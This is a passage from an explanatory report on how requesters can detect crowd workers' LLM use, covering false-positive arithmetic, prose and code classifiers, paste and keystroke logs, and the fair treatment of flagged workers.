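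The same arithmetic applies to vendors' figures. Prolific offers requesters an "authenticity check" for LLM use and reports that 98.7 percent of its flags are correct, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. Both figures can be true only if at least about 30 percent of the people tested were LLM users. In a study where 3 percent of participants use an LLM, with the same false positive rate, at most 84 percent of the flags would be correct, even if the check caught every LLM user.

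Such low rates do occur. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that ran a Prolific detection tool on surveys from 13 companies. The tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies and around 16 percent of 400 responses from the other. If its false positive rate was also 0.6 percent, about 29 of the fewer than 48 flags at the 12 companies would be errors, compared with two or three of the about 64 flags at the other.

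### Estimating a share

A requester who wants to accuse a worker needs strong evidence about that worker. One who only wants to know what share of the answers came from LLMs can accept many wrong flags, provided the error rates are known. The flag rate is the sum of the correct and the wrong flags:

flag rate = detection rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

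prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

With the illustrative rates, a flag rate of 20 percent implies a prevalence of (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 31 percent. The margin of error from chance variation is about 4 percentage points either way with 1,000 workers and about 14 with 100.

Errors in the assumed rates can matter more. If the method flags 3 percent of workers, the estimated share of LLM users is 1.7 percent. But if the true false positive rate is 3 percent instead of the assumed 2, there may be no LLM users.

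The detection rate is harder to measure, because the requester needs examples of how workers really use LLMs. When Zhang, Katoh and Pei compared survey answers with LLM references, their strictest threshold flagged 0.2 percent of answers from 2021 and 2.1 percent of recent ones. About 3 percent of the recent answers came from LLMs if that threshold catches 60 percent of LLM-written answers, and about 20 percent did if it catches only 10 percent. A requester who measures the detection rate on unedited LLM output will probably overestimate it, and so underestimate how many answers came from LLMs.

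### Classifiers on prose

An LLM-text classifier scores each answer separately, so it can flag an LLM-written answer even if only one person in the pool used an LLM. Early classifiers were often poor. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023), Orenstrakh, Karnalim and colleagues tested eight of them in April 2023 on written assignments that students had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero wrongly flagged 52 of the 114 assignments, while the other seven each flagged between 0 and 20.

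The commercial classifiers have since become much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only one of them, Pangram, could keep false positives at or below 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. The choice of tool matters a great deal, because open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78 percent of human text, according to BFI's research brief on the same study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

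Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial classifiers on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 established writers and predated 2022. Three leading LLMs wrote the others, either from a request of a few words or after reading five passages by a writer whose style they had to imitate.

| Classifier | Human passages flagged | LLM passages missed, short request | LLM passages missed, imitated style |
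|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

No similarity detector comes close to these results on prose. But most crowd answers are far shorter than 500 words, and all three classifiers lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. On one of Xu and Malkin's open questions, suspected LLM users wrote a median of 31 words, and everyone else wrote a median of 12.

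*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* tested six freely available detectors on answers to three real surveys. The best detector for each survey had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.93 when an LLM had written the answers from the questions alone, and 0.64 to 0.74 when the LLM had only revised a person's answers. For agents that imitated a particular respondent, the best AUC was 0.55 to 0.68, not far above chance.

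Asking a chatbot whether short answers are LLM-written can be worse than guessing. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, Leinonen and Denny (2026) had GPT-4o classify one-sentence answers from a programming course. It flagged real students' answers as LLM-written 67 percent of the time and its own answers 30 percent of the time. When they had asked it to write like a student, it flagged its own answers 3 percent of the time.

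Even an accurate classifier does not show what the LLM contributed. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts in that study. After an LLM lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. The flags were correct about LLM use, but the content was still the researchers' own, and polishing is the kind of help requesters most often accept. But both classifiers missed more than 96 percent of LLM text that had been rewritten with software meant to make it look human.

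A worker's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with each answer they submit. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates per essay, but the rates per applicant were higher because each applicant submitted several essays. Counting "mixed" verdicts as LLM use raised the rates further. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of answers and its errors are independent, about 10 percent of honest workers who submit 20 answers will get at least one flag.

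A requester could require two classifiers to agree before treating an answer as LLM-written, but this would miss more LLM use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the same two tools on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. The tools disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those cases only Pangram had flagged the article.

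### People writing in a second language

In 2023, seven widely used classifiers wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) links the errors to predictable wording, which many classifiers treat as a sign of an LLM. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the classifiers became more likely to label them human-written.

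Newer evidence is more mixed. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. This is the company's own finding, and crowd workers' answers are usually that short. The paper also mentions anecdotes about classifiers flagging autistic writers, for whom there is less data.

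Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT came out. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. After human editing, one detector's rate fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, while another's rose from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. The bias therefore depends on the detector, and improving the English does not reliably lower the risk of a false positive.

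Park and colleagues had no native speakers for comparison and did not test Pangram or GPTZero, while Epoch AI's passages came from established writers. Neither study tested a commercial classifier on 30-word answers by people writing in a second language. A requester who recruits such people should first test the classifier on answers they are known to have written alone.

### Classifiers on code

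Code is harder to classify than prose, especially when a person and an LLM have both worked on it. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small LLM on human code and another on LLM-written code, then compared the probabilities the two versions assigned to each piece of a file. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of human files, the best variants caught an average of 48 percent of files across six kinds of LLM involvement. They did well on files an LLM had written from scratch and badly on human files in which an LLM had filled gaps. Older methods based only on predictability caught less than 1 percent, no better than chance.

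The false positive rate was also low on other human code, at between 0.55 and 0.81 percent on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. Those files came from software projects, however, and short solutions to a set task may give different results.

Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, tested classifiers on two million code samples, including output from 77 LLMs. They judged performance far below what practical use requires, particularly for unfamiliar programming languages, new kinds of software and code of mixed origin. A chatbot used as a detector at least flags programs less readily than short answers. In Leinonen and Denny's test, GPT-4o labelled only 1 to 3 percent of real students' programs as LLM-written, but it recognised just 5 percent of its own programs on one task and 42 percent on the other.

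### Pasting, typing and time

A record of typing and pasting shows how someone entered an answer, whatever the finished answer looks like. In *PasteTrace*, McDonald, Robertson and Peruma (2025) built a code editor that logs every change and hides invisible characters in copied code, so that a later paste reveals where the code came from. They gave it to students in two programming courses, told them they could plagiarise, and posted solutions online for them to find. PasteTrace caught 15 of the 16 who plagiarised and wrongly flagged one other student. MOSS caught 9, with two false positives, if every reported link counted, and 5, with no false positives, if only strong links counted.

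The wrongly flagged student had pasted in code from an earlier project and then spent about eight hours improving it. The plagiarist whom PasteTrace missed had typed out a program while watching a video of someone writing it. Two other students submitted unmodified ChatGPT programs for the same task. MOSS found only a minor link between the two programs, but the paste log revealed both.

A single copy or paste recorded in the browser is weak evidence of LLM use. About 31 percent of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something at least once, so their rule required longer passages or a paste for every open question. Counting how often people left the survey page produced many false positives and false negatives. Prolific's check combines more than 15 such behaviours but covers only free-text questions, so it cannot help with labels and ratings.

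Logs can also fail without anyone retyping an answer. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy-and-paste on Mechanical Turk, 14 percent of responses arrived without keystroke data, perhaps because those participants had altered the page's code. In a later test with AI agents that operate a browser, Perplexity's agent triggered paste events, but Claude's filled in text without any keyboard or paste events. A requester who checks only for pastes would miss Claude's agent, but would catch it by also checking for text that appeared without typing. When asked, the two agents admitted AI use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed.

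Completion time is common but weak evidence of LLM use. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen LLM answers in their data, 28 named unusual speed as a sign. But the suspected LLM users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower than the rest. Completion time is convincing only when a worker finishes faster than anyone could read the task and type the answer.

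For programming tasks, saved versions show both what was written and when. Racovan and colleagues looked for at least 30 new lines appearing at a rate of 15 or more per minute. Some of these bursts at Purdue were innocent, since students had pasted code from the assignment itself. Among the 150 students with the highest suspicion scores, staff found too little evidence in only four cases. Four in 150 is not a false positive rate, because nobody knows whether the other 146 had all used an LLM.

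### Style across answers, and follow-up questions

A worker who uses an LLM for some answers may show a sudden change of style, though McDonald and colleagues point out that beginners may have no settled style to depart from. A worker who uses an LLM for every answer will not show such a change, so too little variation in style may be more revealing than too much.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* uses this idea to find agents that imitate a respondent. It compares the length of each respondent's shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely the answers follow the questions and how many questions they answered. In one survey, people typically answered 2 of the open questions, while agents answered 10. With five respondents known to be human as a baseline and a false positive rate of 5 percent, the method caught 28 percent of the agents, compared with 12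 percent for the best text detectors. If 8 percent of respondents were agents, about two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong.

A requester can also ask a worker to explain an answer or solve a similar task under supervision. This tests the worker's understanding, which is related to LLM use but not the same. At Purdue, students flagged for LLM use averaged 62 percent in supervised exams, while the others averaged 73.5 percent. The difference between the groups is clear, but it cannot show whether a particular student used an LLM. A worker who asked an LLM for advice and understood it would pass, while a nervous worker who answered alone might fail. There appear to be no published error rates for follow-up interviews with crowd workers.

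Written follow-up questions are cheaper, but a worker can give those to an LLM too. Some questions exploit this. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80 percent of suspected LLM users described it as a sphere or spherical, while 69 percent of the others said it was round or a circle. However, a worker who writes "sphere" may just be precise. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67 percent of suspected LLM users answered correctly, compared with 91 percent of the others, although the LLMs that Xu and Malkin tried all got it right. The suspected LLM users may have answered this question themselves without reading it, so a wrong answer points to carelessness rather than LLM use.

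### When similarity adds information

A second method is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. In the job with 3 percent prevalence, 18 flags are right and 19 are wrong. Suppose the requester then compares the flagged answers with LLM references, and this comparison matches 30 percent of LLM-written answers and 1 percent of others. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first method, about 5 correct flags and 0.2 wrong ones remain, so 97 percent are right. But if both methods respond to the same tidy, generic wording, the comparison might match 14 of the 18 correct flags and 10 of the 19 wrong ones. Only 58 percent of the flags that both methods agree on would then be right.

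Similarity in meaning to an LLM's answer probably overlaps a lot with what a prose classifier has already detected. A long run of identical words is more independent evidence, because a classifier can flag an answer for its style even if no other text contains the same sentence. In code, JPlag ignores names and comments, which a classifier can use, so a structural match adds evidence to a flag based on style.

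A paste record shows that text came from outside, and a close match with a reference answer suggests where. Similarity can also reveal copying that the paste record misses. MOSS strongly linked the student who had typed out a program from a video to four others who had plagiarised, so the two tools together caught all 16. McDonald and colleagues considered that link a coincidence, because the student had used a different source and programs for this task tend to look alike.

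Labels and ratings contain no text to classify and usually involve nothing to paste, so agreement with an LLM may be the only evidence in the answers themselves. Similarity can also link two workers. A classifier may flag both, but it cannot show that they submitted the same text or that one person might hold both accounts. PasteTrace can trace code from one person to another, as it did for two of the students, but only if both work in its editor. A similarity detector needs only the finished answers.

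### Treatment of workers and of the data

Flags miss many LLM users, so removing the flagged answers still leaves many LLM answers in a dataset. In the example with 30 percent prevalence, 120 of the 806 remaining workers, or 15 percent, are LLM users. If their answers average one point higher than the others on a five-point scale, they still raise the overall average by 0.15 points. Xu and Malkin found significant differences between suspected LLM users and other participants on six of nine opinion questions. For example, the suspected users were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, though some may have clicked at random.

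Wrong removals can also bias the data. The 14 innocent workers in the example are only 2 percent of the 700 who worked alone. But if all 14 belong to a group of 70 who write in a second language, the dataset loses a fifth of that group.

A worker wrongly refused pay for Xu and Malkin's short survey would have lost $1.25, but the damage to the worker's record can be more serious. Like many requesters, Xu and Malkin admitted only people with an approval rate above 98 percent, so two rejections in 100 submissions are enough to exclude someone. A contractor at an AI developer can lose their job over a wrong finding.

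Researchers often act on weak evidence. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 respondents had seen LLM answers. Of these, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, 7 withheld payment and 13 took no action against anyone. Only 5 had used an automated detector, and the most common signs were speed and impressions, such as a style that seemed AI-like. Twenty-five excluded the suspicious answers from their data, 12 kept them with a label and 6 kept them without one.

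Prolific treats excluding someone from the analysis and rejecting their submission as separate decisions. It tells participants not to use AI unless a task instructs them to, and *What are authenticity checks?* says the checks look at how they complete a study, not at what they write. Prolific advises requesters to approve submissions rated "High" as usual and review "Mixed" ones case by case, since these may be false positives. Its advice on preventing AI-generated answers says the recommended techniques can inform a decision to exclude someone but are not in themselves grounds for rejection. A requester's own similarity score would hardly be stronger grounds.

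Xu and Malkin think such rules protect participants but probably lead researchers to underreport LLM use. In their own study, they paid everyone, whether or not they suspected LLM use. A requester who does the same can exclude doubtful answers on weaker evidence, because a mistake removes an honest answer from the dataset but the worker still gets paid.
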